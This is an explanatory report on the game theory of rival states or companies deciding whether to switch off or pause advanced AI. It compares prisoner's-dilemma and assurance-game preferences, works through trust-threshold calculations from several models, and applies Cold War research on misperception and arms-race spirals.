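# Reassurance signals and misperceived preferences when rivals decide whether to switch off AI

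## What does it mean for rivals to misread each other's wish to switch off AI?

International relations scholars have long studied how two states that would both rather avoid a conflict can still end up in one because neither trusts the other's intentions. Arms races are the usual example. Several writers have since applied this reasoning to advanced AI, asking whether two rivals could stop building or running systems that endanger them both, and what might prevent this even if both wanted to stop.

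Suppose two states each run powerful AI systems, and engineers in both countries see signs that people may lose control of these systems. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use "loss of control" for the possibility that people can no longer meaningfully constrain a system's behaviour, even when it acts in ways nobody intended. Each government would switch its systems off if the other did the same. But each sees the other's data centres still running, concludes that the other side intends to win, and keeps its own systems on.

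### Who the rivals are, and what they would switch off

The rivals may be states or companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) or pause. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models companies that repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The real rivalry involves both states and companies. Patell and Guest (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Restraint* that American companies currently seem to have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI, while the acts that foreign governments fear most would presumably come from the American government. Foreign observers may also think these companies and their government are closer than they are. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private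 laboratory, as an extension of American state power. A company's commercial training run can therefore look like a national decision to observers abroad.

Switching off AI means halting systems that are already running, or halting the training of new ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once a dangerous system exists, limits on training lose much of their relevance and governments have to restrict the system's use instead. A state that halts a training run gives up a more capable system later on, while a state that halts running systems immediately loses whatever they contributed to its research, economy or defence.

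Wanting to stop is also different from being able to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Halt" for a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, and "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments impose a Halt on demand. A government might want a Halt but have no such machinery at home, and its rival would see only that the systems were still running.

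### Why stopping alone is frightening

A state that stops alone suffers the disadvantages of restraint immediately and may gain little safety, since its rival's systems can still escape control. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the fear in terms of relative power, because domination by a better-equipped opponent is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is a future one. On that view, whoever pauses first loses security as long as the other side continues.

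At the extreme, states fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Nobody knows whether AI can provide one. Patell and Guest stress that the leading state would also have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear, which would be technically demanding. Governments may still act on the fear despite these doubts.

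Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this fear can outweigh the fear of AI itself. In it, an American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers the result, whether Chinese dominance or a Chinese loss of control, as bad as an American loss of control. That government goes ahead because building carries the lower risk of disaster, even though it has no desire to win.

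The political scientist Robert Jervis thought a state's vulnerability to being cheated mattered more than anything else. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he argued that a state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see what the other does, while a state that one betrayal could ruin has to act on the first ambiguous sign. A government that expects a rival's AI lead to come quickly and last will see itself as the second kind of state. If it expects to catch up later, it can be more patient.

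### Two orders of preference

Each side either stops or continues, so there are four possible outcomes. Two ways of ranking them matter most in this subject.

| Rank for each side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Continue while the other stops | Both stop |
| Second | Both stop | Continue while the other stops |
| Third | Both continue | Both continue |
| Worst | Stop while the other continues | Stop while the other continues |

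In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped than if both continued. A rival with these preferences, called a racing rival, would continue even if it were sure that the other side was stopping. In an assurance game, each side most prefers that both stop, but would rather continue than stop alone. A rival with these preferences, called a willing rival, would stop if it were confident that the other would stop too.

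The assurance game is also called the "trust dilemma" or "stag hunt". The second name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that another is about to leave will go after a rabbit, because otherwise he may eat nothing.

Willing and racing rivals differ only in how they rank their top two outcomes. A rival that expects the other side to continue is choosing between the bottom two, which both types rank the same way. So a willing rival that expects no restraint behaves exactly as a racing rival does, and an observer watching its data centres cannot tell which it is.

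Writers disagree about which ranking fits AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman argue for a trust dilemma. The disagreement depends largely on what the winner would get. If continuing alone brings a controllable system and lasting dominance, a government may well prefer that outcome to all others. If it is likely to bring a war, or a system that even the winner cannot control, stopping together looks better. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also compare American and Chinese AI policy to a stag hunt, but the gains they have in mind are commerce and avoiding dangerous mistakes. Their argument is little evidence that either government wants a shutdown.

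The two sides may also rank the outcomes differently. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a case in which one player has assurance-game preferences and the other has prisoner's-dilemma preferences. The only stable result is that neither cooperates. A state that would switch off its AI if its rival did too, but refuses because the rival has prisoner's-dilemma preferences, has not misread its rival.

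### The misreading itself

Both sides may instead hold the assurance-game ranking while each believes the other holds the prisoner's-dilemma ranking. Each state then expects its rival to continue whatever happens, so it continues too, because stopping alone would bring its worst outcome. Both end up with an outcome they rank third, although the one they both rank first was available. Each state reasons soundly from a mistaken belief about its rival, and every day that the rival continues seems to confirm that belief.

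The psychologist Scott Plous named this situation the perceptual dilemma. As Plous (1993) defined it in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, both sides most prefer mutual arms reductions and least prefer disarming while the other arms, but each thinks the other would most like to be the only one armed. In the AI version, switching off takes the place of disarming.

Rivals can misread each other because each side knows how it ranks the outcomes but can only estimate the other's ranking. A government may also fail to consider the outcome that both sides would like best. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the results if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

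Correcting one mistaken belief may not be enough to get both states to switch off their AI. The first state might learn that its rival is willing to switch off, but think the rival still sees it as wanting to race. It will then expect the rival to keep its AI running out of fear, and so will keep its own running too. Each state therefore has to judge both what the other wants and what the other believes about it.

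Preparations made out of caution can deepen the suspicion. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. A state might speed up a training run only to avoid falling behind, but its rival would still face a more capable opponent. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) use the term only for games in which ordinary players have assurance-game preferences, and note that some authors apply it to prisoner's dilemmas.

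Reassurance is action meant to convince a rival that one would not exploit its restraint. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis contrasts it with deterrence. Deterrence requires a state to show that it will not back down under threat, while reassurance requires it to show that it will hold back if the other side does. Words alone are usually cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for the speaker whether they are true or false. A rival that intends to keep racing would also like to be believed when it says "We will stop if you stop," so the promise does little to distinguish it from a rival that is willing to stop.

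A costly signal carries more information because a racing rival would lose or risk too much by copying it. Military cuts are a standard example. Yoder and Haynes explain that they deprive an expansionist state of the chance to attack, which a state with no such plans does not miss. The cuts can still leave a peaceful state exposed. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

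### Three obstacles that look alike from outside

Two states may both keep their AI running because they want to win, because they doubt the other's wishes, or because they cannot check what the other does. These causes produce the same visible behaviour but call for different remedies. Acemoglu and Wolitzky make part of this distinction, using "mistrust" for uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities and "misperception" for imperfect observation of its actions. These terms can confuse readers of Plous, because the false belief about preferences that he describes is a case of what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call mistrust.

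A rival that really wants to win cannot truthfully reassure the other side. If the other side understood that rival's preferences better, it would have less reason to stop. An agreement may still be possible, because even this kind of rival prefers a joint halt to a joint race. If monitoring let each side detect cheating quickly, and each believed the other would restart its systems in response, neither could expect to continue alone for long. In practice, they would be choosing between a joint halt and a joint race. Some governments might be so sure of winning that they prefer an open race even to a joint halt, and they fit neither column of the table.

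Doubt about what the other side wants is the one obstacle that reassurance alone can remove. Two rivals who are both willing to switch off AI already want the same outcome, and each lacks only enough confidence that the other will stop. How much confidence each needs depends on what it stands to lose, and a numerical model can make this relationship precise.

Even a state that fully trusts a rival government's intentions may be unable to check whether the rival's AI is off, which is a separate problem. A company or military unit might keep a system running without its government's knowledge. The remedy is verification, meaning ways for one side to check what the other is running or training. Good verification can also make up for missing trust, since a state that can see its rival's systems are idle has less need to know why. This is why Katzke and Futerman put their main hope in verification,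 even though they think both sides should prefer restraint. Verification can substitute for trust only if it reveals a restart early enough for the other side to respond.

### A shared wish to stop is a hypothesis

None of this shows that any two actual rivals both want to switch off their AI. Katzke and Futerman derive the preference by assuming that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put survival first. They adopt these assumptions to criticise the case for racing and do not defend them. Their argument is about what governments should prefer if the assumptions hold, which is weaker than evidence of what American or Chinese leaders do prefer. Preferences can also change. Even Plous, who used surveys of legislators to argue that the nuclear arms race had become a perceptual dilemma, accepted that Soviet and American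 preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

The hypothesis needs testing because a mistake in either direction can do serious harm. Jervis contrasts the outbreak of war in 1914, which many historians trace to mutual fear, with British policy in the 1930s, which took full account of the other side's supposed security needs and still ended in war. A government that wrongly believes its rival is determined to race may pass up a shutdown that both sides wanted, while one that wrongly believes its rival is willing to stop may end up stopping alone.

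## When would both rivals prefer to stop, and why might they still continue?

Writers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, mainly because they differ on what a state would gain by continuing while its rival stopped. Their models show which assumptions lead to each answer.

### What the winner would get

If states care most about survival, as Katzke and Futerman assume, a state wants superintelligence only to keep a rival from getting it first. Once the rival has stopped, building superintelligence wouldn't make the state any safer, so if building it is even modestly dangerous, both states are better off stopping.

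They see danger at every stage of a race. A rival that expects to be overpowered may attack data centres and chip factories before the project is complete, perhaps betting that a limited strike would not start a nuclear war. Better security would not remove this risk, because a rival that cannot keep pace by stealing the research has more reason to attack. The finished system might also escape control, because a jump in capability sudden enough to give a state a decisive lead would leave little time to develop safeguards. Even an obedient system would give the few people who controlled it power over their own country.

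The last of these dangers may not deter every leader. Katzke and Futerman are writing about American democracy, but a ruler who expected to be one of those few people might see the extra power as a benefit. Governments may also want to win to gain wealth or influence, motives that a model based on survival leaves out.

Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, do give victory a value of its own. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the two sides sabotage each other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and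 misaligned AI.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives an exact condition for the dilemma to arise. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each of two countries chooses either baseline development or accelerated development, which puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

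A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose the first country gets 10, the second gets 2, and a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a 25 percent chance of being first. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost is 1, each country prefers to accelerate whatever the other does, but if it is 3, each prefers caution as long as the other is cautious too.

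The models therefore differ less than their names suggest. Despite its title, the report by Abraham and colleagues allows for both games, and Katzke and Futerman in effect describe a case in which winning adds little and the danger is large. The remaining dispute is over how large the prize is compared with the danger, which cannot be settled by algebra.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, so in their cooperative outcome the countries race more slowly but neither stops. Both countries in the model have the same information and view of the risks, so neither can misjudge the other's preferences. The model can therefore show when both would prefer caution, but it cannot show one country failing to see that the other prefers it.

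### A model built around the cost of losing control

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes the same comparison in more detail. A racing state continues with ordinary precautions, while a pausing state stops temporarily to make its work as safe as possible. Five quantities determine the payoffs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap, or how far the frontrunner leads the laggard | 0 for equal rivals, with no upper limit |
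| W | Winner's advantage, or how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely | 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything |
| C | Cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 | Can be greater than 1 |
| σ | Technological uncertainty | Above 0 |
| s | Safety level, or the chance that the winner keeps control of its system | 1 for a pause, 0.85 for a race |

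The paper's safety level for a race implies a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In one set of results, 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more. The paper acknowledges that such estimates are very uncertain.

The first step is to find each side's chance of winning. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

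P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Equal rivals each have a 0.5 chance of winning. A larger σ moves the chances closer to 0.5, so a given lead helps less. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in its formulas, so in practice σ measures how much luck affects the result.

The second step accounts for the speed that a state gains by taking fewer precautions. This race boost, written here as b, equals (1 − s)/σ. If P is a state's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, its chance becomes

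- P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−b)) if it races while the other pauses
- P / (P + (1 − P)e^b) if it pauses while the other races.

The third step combines these chances with the payoffs. A state's expected payoff is

chance of winning × [own s − (1 − own s)C] + chance of losing × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s)C].

The first bracket covers a win, which gives the state 1 if it keeps control and −C if it does not. The second covers a loss. A state that loses to a rival that keeps control gets 1 − W, which is zero if the winner takes everything. If the rival loses control, both states get −C, because an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens everyone.

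Each state then has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it pauses if its rival pauses:

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−b)) × (1 − P) − 1.

Above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races:

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^b − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

In both formulas, s is the safety level of a race and P is the state's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. The frontrunner has the larger P, so its thresholds are lower and it is more willing to pause.

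Comparing C with both states' thresholds gives four situations, which the paper calls worlds. In "Safe Harmony", the cost of losing control is so high that both pause. In "Preemption", both race, because each fears its rival's lead more than it fears disaster. In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to pause, so the outcome is stable whether both pause or both race. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

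Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, but it also covers pairs of states in which one would pause if the other did, while the other would race regardless.

### Two equal rivals, worked through

The paper gives no worked payoffs, so the numbers here are this report's own calculations from the formulas in the paper's appendix. For two equal rivals in a winner-take-all contest with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.2, the race boost is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. A state that races while its rival pauses therefore wins with probability 0.68, and the pausing rival wins with probability 0.32.

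Suppose first that each state considers losing control one and a half times as bad as a safe win is good, so C = 1.5. The payoffs are:

- If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.50.
- If one races while the other pauses, the racer gets 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5), which is about 0.42.
- If both race, each gets 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5, which is 0.20.
- If one pauses while the other races, the pausing state gets 0.32 − 0.68 × 0.15 × 1.5, which is about 0.17.

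Lowering C to 0.5 and changing nothing else gives the last column of this table.

| Outcome for one state | C = 1.5 | C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race while the other pauses | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Both race | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Pause while the other races | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Two willing rivals (C = 1.5) play an assurance game, because each gets a higher payoff from pausing together than from racing alone. Racing alone has the higher payoff for two racing rivals (C = 0.5), so they play a prisoner's dilemma.

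The states in the two columns have the same technology, chances and prize, and differ only in how much they fear losing control. In this model, that hidden fear distinguishes a rival willing to stop from one that will race.

With these settings, equal rivals are in the Trust world when C lies between about 0.76 and 2.16. Below that range both race, and above it both pause. If luck matters less, so that σ falls to 0.1, the range runs from about 1.59 to 8.86. A state then needs a greater fear of losing control before it will pause at all, and a far greater fear before it will pause alone. A smaller prize reduces the fear needed. With σ still at 0.1, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 brings the bottom of the range down to about 0.81.

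*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that the cost governments see in losing control has been rising. Its evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. These events suggest growing concern, but signing a declaration or opening an institute required no government to give up a lead, so a state with C = 0.5 could have done either as easily as one with C = 1.5.

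### How much trust a willing rival needs

A willing rival will stop if the other side is likely enough to stop too. The lowest probability that is enough is the rival's trust threshold, and the four payoffs determine it.

Let q be the probability that the other side stops. A state that stops can expect

q × (both pause) + (1 − q) × (pause alone).

A state that continues can expect

q × (race alone) + (1 − q) × (both race).

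Setting the two equal and solving for q gives

trust threshold = (both race − pause alone) / [(both race − pause alone) + (both pause − race alone)].

If a state stops and its rival does not, it loses the difference in value between "both race" and "pause alone". If its rival also stops, it gains the difference between "both pause" and "race alone". The threshold is high when the potential loss is large compared with the potential gain.

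With C = 1.5 and σ = 0.2, a willing rival loses about 0.03 if it trusts the other side wrongly and gains about 0.08 if it trusts rightly. The unrounded values give a threshold of about 0.30, so the rival will stop even if it thinks the other side will probably continue, as long as it sees more than about a 30% chance that the other side will stop.

With C = 2 and σ = 0.1, the payoffs become 0.50 if both pause, 0.45 for racing alone, 0.125 if both race and −0.06 for pausing alone. The threshold rises to about 0.79. This state fears losing control more than the state in the first example, yet it needs much stronger assurance because speed now counts for more and a state that pauses alone has only an 18 percent chance of winning.

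In these examples, the necessary level of confidence depends on the harm from stopping alone as well as on the gap between joint restraint and a joint race. Jervis made a similar argument about states that one betrayal could ruin. Katzke and Futerman argue that the confidence needed for verification falls as the gap widens, so even imperfect monitoring could support an agreement. Yet the threshold is much higher in the second example than in the first, even though the gap is wider (0.375 compared with 0.30).

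Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs make the harm of stopping alone small. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the racer gets 2. (Their table describes a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair.) The trust threshold is then 1/9, or about 0.11. But they also assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If stopping alone were worth −10 and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to 11/19, or about 0.58. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but the payoffs would no longer support their confidence that weak verification would be enough.

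In an assurance game, the model from Abraham and colleagues leads to a simpler formula for the trust threshold, which is the gain from accelerating, (0.5 − x)(A − B), divided by the shared cost c. In the earlier example, a gain of 2 and a cost of 3 give a threshold of two-thirds. If the cost rose to 10, the threshold would fall to 0.2. Governments that saw a greater shared danger would therefore need less trust to cooperate, as long as the advantage of moving first did not also grow.

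### Why two willing rivals both continue

Now suppose two willing rivals each have a trust threshold of 0.79. Neither knows how much the other fears losing control. Each thinks there is a 70 percent chance the other is willing and a 30 percent chance it will race regardless.

Each state thinks its rival is probably willing to stop, but has some doubt. Even if it assumes that a willing rival will certainly stop, it puts the chance of the other side stopping at only 0.70. Stopping is then worth about 0.33 to each state and continuing about 0.35, so both continue. Each ends up with 0.125, although both could have had 0.50 by stopping.

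If each state instead put the chance at 90 percent, two willing rivals could both stop. Stopping would be worth about 0.44 and continuing about 0.42, as long as each expected a willing rival to stop.

That last condition is hard to meet, because a willing rival stops only if it expects the other side to stop too. Suppose the first state is 90 percent sure that the second is willing, but sees only a 60 percent chance that the second, if willing, trusts it enough to stop. It then puts the chance that the second state stops at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, well below the 0.79 it needs, so it continues. To stop, it would have to be about 88 percent sure that a willing rival trusted it.

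*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* describes how the same two doubts, about an opponent's hostility and beliefs, can produce spirals of fear and aggression.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two states that decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, when neither knows how inclined the other is to arm. Both almost certainly prefer that neither arms, but there is a small chance that either is a type that always arms. Under some conditions, this small chance makes an arms race certain in the only equilibrium. An earlier working paper with the same title (Baliga and Sjöström, 2001) calls the process behind this a multiplier effect.

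To see how doubt can spread, suppose each government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival will race regardless. If not, the rival is willing to stop, but its trust threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 1.

There is a 10 percent chance that the rival is a racing state, so the chance that it stops can be no higher than 0.90, and any willing state with a threshold above 0.90 continues. Both governments can work this out, so each lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival stops to about 0.79. States with thresholds between 0.79 and 0.90 now continue too, which lowers the chance to 0.66. Further rounds of this reasoning lower it to 0.52, 0.36 and then 0.18, which is below even the lowest threshold, so every willing state continues and every possible pair of states races.

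The result depends on how many states need a lot of trust. If the thresholds of willing states lay between 0 and 0.5, a 90 percent chance of restraint would satisfy all of them and the process would never begin. Baliga and Sjöström also find that talks can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero when the chance that a state is the type that always arms is small enough. The models do not address whether governments have real grounds for their doubts or misjudge each other for other reasons.

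### A pause is not a shutdown

These calculations depart from the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which treats C as an objective cost that both states share and leaves differing beliefs about it for later work. Giving each state its own private C doesn't change the formulas, because each state's payoff depends on its own C and not on the other's. But the paper's four worlds describe what states would do if they knew each other's payoffs, so the trust thresholds and the examples of doubt go beyond what the paper establishes.

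A state's willingness to stop can also change with its position in the race. With C = 1 and σ = 0.2, two equal states are in the Trust world. If one gains a lead of Δ = 0.2, enough to win 73 percent of races at equal speed, they move to Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. The laggard fears losing control as much as before, but it has less to gain from a joint pause because it would probably lose the slower contest too. A government's correct judgment of its rival may therefore become wrong as the capability gap changes.

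The minimum C also depends on the assumed risk. If racing carried a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, equal rivals with σ = 0.2 would pause together only if C were at least 0.76. With a 5 percent chance, C would have to be at least 1.21.

The model also allows each state only one decision, whereas governments can watch each other and respond. Abraham and colleagues extend their own model over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary progress. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and caution brings greater benefits in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Like verification, this threat works only if each side learns of cheating in time to respond. Root, however, finds that repeated rounds make the rivalry worse, so repetition does not guarantee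 restraint.

The most important limit is that in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one state still wins even if both pause. The payoff of 0.50 for a joint pause represents an even chance of building superintelligence safely and taking the whole prize. Even a state that pauses alone wins 32 percent of the time in the first example. The model therefore fits a slowdown in training new systems better than a lasting shutdown, in which a state halts its work and gives up the contest.

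The same formulas can be adapted to a lasting shutdown. Suppose a state that stops cannot win, so a rival that continues is certain to reach superintelligence. Suppose also that a joint shutdown is worth 0.50 to each side, the same as a joint pause. W stays at 1 and s at 0.85.

A state that continues alone now gets 0.85 − 0.15C, while a state that stops alone gets −0.15C. With C = 1.5, continuing alone is worth 0.625, more than the 0.50 from a joint shutdown. So the state that was a willing rival when the choice was a pause is now a racing rival. It would prefer a joint shutdown only if it feared losing control more, with C above about 2.33.

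The value of the present situation also matters. If a joint shutdown were worth 0.70 to each side, C would only have to be above 1. A government content with the current balance of power would be easier to persuade than one that hoped AI would improve its position. An observer judging a rival's willingness to shut down AI therefore has to estimate how satisfied the rival is as well as how afraid.

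Trust also becomes more important. In the original model, a state that fears losing control enough will pause alone, because pausing still gives it some chance of winning safely. In the shutdown version, stopping alone does not reduce the danger, because the rival's system carries the same 15 percent risk. A state whose rival continues therefore always does better to continue too, however much it fears losing control. With a joint shutdown worth 0.50, the trust threshold is about 0.81 when a state considers losing control three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3), and still about 0.27 when it considers losing control ten times as bad (C = 10).

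## How do rivals come to misread each other?

A rival that is willing to switch off its AI must first have enough confidence in the other side, which it can gain only by watching what the other side does. Governments can count missiles or data centres fairly well and still misjudge what the other government wants. Most research on how this happens comes from the Cold War and concerns nuclear weapons.

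Jervis gave the best-known account in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and developed it in his 1978 article on the security dilemma.

### How a spiral builds

Jervis starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to make and enforce laws between them. Each state has to look after its own safety, so even states that are satisfied with the present situation can fail to reach goals they know they share. Between two such states, a spiral can build in four steps:

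1. One state takes a defensive step. For example, it speeds up the training of an AI system because it is afraid of falling behind.
2. The rival sees that a more capable system is on the way. It cannot see the fear behind the decision, so it treats the faster training as a bid for superiority.
3. The rival speeds up its own training in answer.
4. The first state knows that it meant no harm and assumes that the rival knows this too. It therefore rules out fear as the reason for the rival's answer and concludes that the rival wants to win.

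The first state now feels less safe than it did at the start, so it speeds up again and the next round begins.

The fourth step causes much of the misreading. Suppose, for illustration, that the first state begins by thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the other side is a racing rival, which would accelerate 90 percent of the time. The first state thinks a willing rival would have nothing to fear from it, and so would accelerate only 10 percent of the time. The first state accelerates, and the other side does too. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the first state's estimate that the other side is racing rises from 30 to about 79 percent. After a second identical round, it reaches about 97 percent.

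Now suppose the first state understands how threatening it looks and realises that a frightened but willing rival would accelerate 80 percent of the time. The same two rounds then raise its estimate of the probability that the rival is hostile only from 30 to about 35 percent. The rival behaves the same way in both cases, so the first state becomes almost certain of the rival's hostility in the earlier case only because it underestimates how much it frightens others.

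Writers on the arms race have used the hydrogen bomb as an example. American leaders could have sought a ban on testing the bomb, but they decided to develop and test it to keep their military superiority, and the Soviet Union tried to catch up. American leaders believed that the Soviet Union would have tested the bomb and exploited its advantage if it had been first. These events fit the four steps, but they don't prove that the Soviet government would have accepted a ban, because a Soviet Union determined to get ahead would also have tried to catch up.

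Some conditions make rivals more likely to read each other as hostile. In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and observers cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI may often be hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A system that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair its own networks or break into a rival's, so an observer who knows what the system can do may still not know how its owner intends to use it.

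### Explaining a rival by its character

People tend to attribute their own actions to circumstances and other people's to character. Governments have a particular reason to do the same, because officials know about the budget fights, intelligence warnings and fear of falling behind that led to their own decision but see only the result of their rival's. Two governments may therefore speed up AI development for the same reason, while each believes that only the other had a choice.

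An observer who already thinks a rival is hostile can treat its aggressive acts as evidence of its character and its friendly acts as evidence of its circumstances. If the rival slows its AI programme, for example, the observer can attribute the delay to a shortage of chips, a technical failure or a weak economy. Ordinary good behaviour will then do little to change the observer's mind.

Leaders may also fail to notice the harm their own precautions do. Jervis observed that those who do not understand the security dilemma think building up arms costs only money, and believe that adding more is the safe choice when in doubt. They set their security requirements too high because they don't see that their own efforts are making the rival more dangerous.

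Capabilities are also easier to observe than intentions. During the Cold War, American debates about the Soviet threat focused mostly on Soviet military capabilities, although a rival that is willing to stop can build the same weapons as one that wants to race.

### Opposite advice about restraint

Jervis contrasted the spiral model with the deterrence model. In the spiral model, conflict grows because states that want safety frighten each other. In the deterrence model, conflict comes from a state that wants to expand and doubts whether others will resist. The models rest on different assumptions about the rival, so they lead to opposite advice.

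| One's own policy | If the rival mainly wants safety | If the rival wants to win |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Reduces its fear and may lead it to hold back too | Looks like weakness and encourages it to press on |
| Firmness | Increases its fear and feeds the spiral | May persuade it that it cannot win |

Neither model is right for every rival. To choose between them, a government has to know what its rival wants, which is usually what people disagree about. Much of the American debate about the Soviet Union was over what the Soviets wanted, and each camp expected a different Soviet response to firm or conciliatory policies.

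A failed policy seldom settles the argument between the deterrence and spiral models, because believers in either can explain the failure. If a rival keeps building after a show of restraint, believers in the deterrence model will say that it saw weakness, while believers in the spiral model will say that the gesture was too small to calm it. If firmness fails, the first group will say that the threat was too weak, and the second that it frightened the rival.

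NIPP (2021), a study from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, checked one prediction associated with the spiral model against the historical record. Critics of new American nuclear programmes had argued since the late 1960s that these would start an arms race, and that American restraint would lead others to show restraint. The study found almost no evidence that inaction on one side led to inaction on the other, but it found many cases in which foreign nuclear developments led American policymakers to re-examine their own forces. In other cases, including President Reagan's missile defence programme, American policy changed because priorities or threats had changed.

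This is evidence against the idea that each side simply copies the other, but it is weaker evidence about what the two sides wanted. Rivals who were willing to hold back but suspicious of each other would react strongly to a new weapon and discount a pause, so they too would match each other's buildups but not each other's pauses. A rival set on racing would also keep building during a pause. The record that NIPP describes fits both explanations, and a researcher would need other evidence of what each side preferred to distinguish between them.

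### Asking people what the superpowers wanted

In the mid-1980s, the prisoner's dilemma was the usual game-theoretic model of the nuclear arms race. It was also central to a wider debate about whether states can cooperate without a higher authority (O'Neill, 1990, *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*). Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, questioned whether the model was correct. He used survey data from the United States Senate and from people who stood in for Soviet political elites, and a review of American and Soviet political declarations.

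To find a perceptual dilemma, a researcher has to compare how each side ranks the outcomes with how it thinks the other side ranks them. The pattern looks like this:

| | What it most prefers | What it thinks the other side most prefers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Both disarm | The Soviet Union arms while the United States disarms |
| Soviet Union | Both disarm | The United States arms while the Soviet Union disarms |

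Plous concluded that the perceptual dilemma might describe the arms race better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players see the same, correct payoffs. In a perceptual dilemma, each player is wrong about the other's preferences, so they see different sets of payoffs and neither set is correct.

For his 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of Soviet and American leaders, and he presented the results as further support for the perceptual dilemma. These legislators had less reason than a superpower's own politicians to present its motives in a good light. But both countries were politically much closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, and their legislators could only infer what the leaders wanted.

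Plous concedes that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, which suggests another way rivals can come to misread each other. Each government's hostile image of the other's preferences may have been accurate when it formed, and may then have persisted after those preferences changed. This can happen even when both governments reason well, because after decades of evidence that a rival wants to win, a careful observer will need a good deal of new evidence to conclude otherwise.

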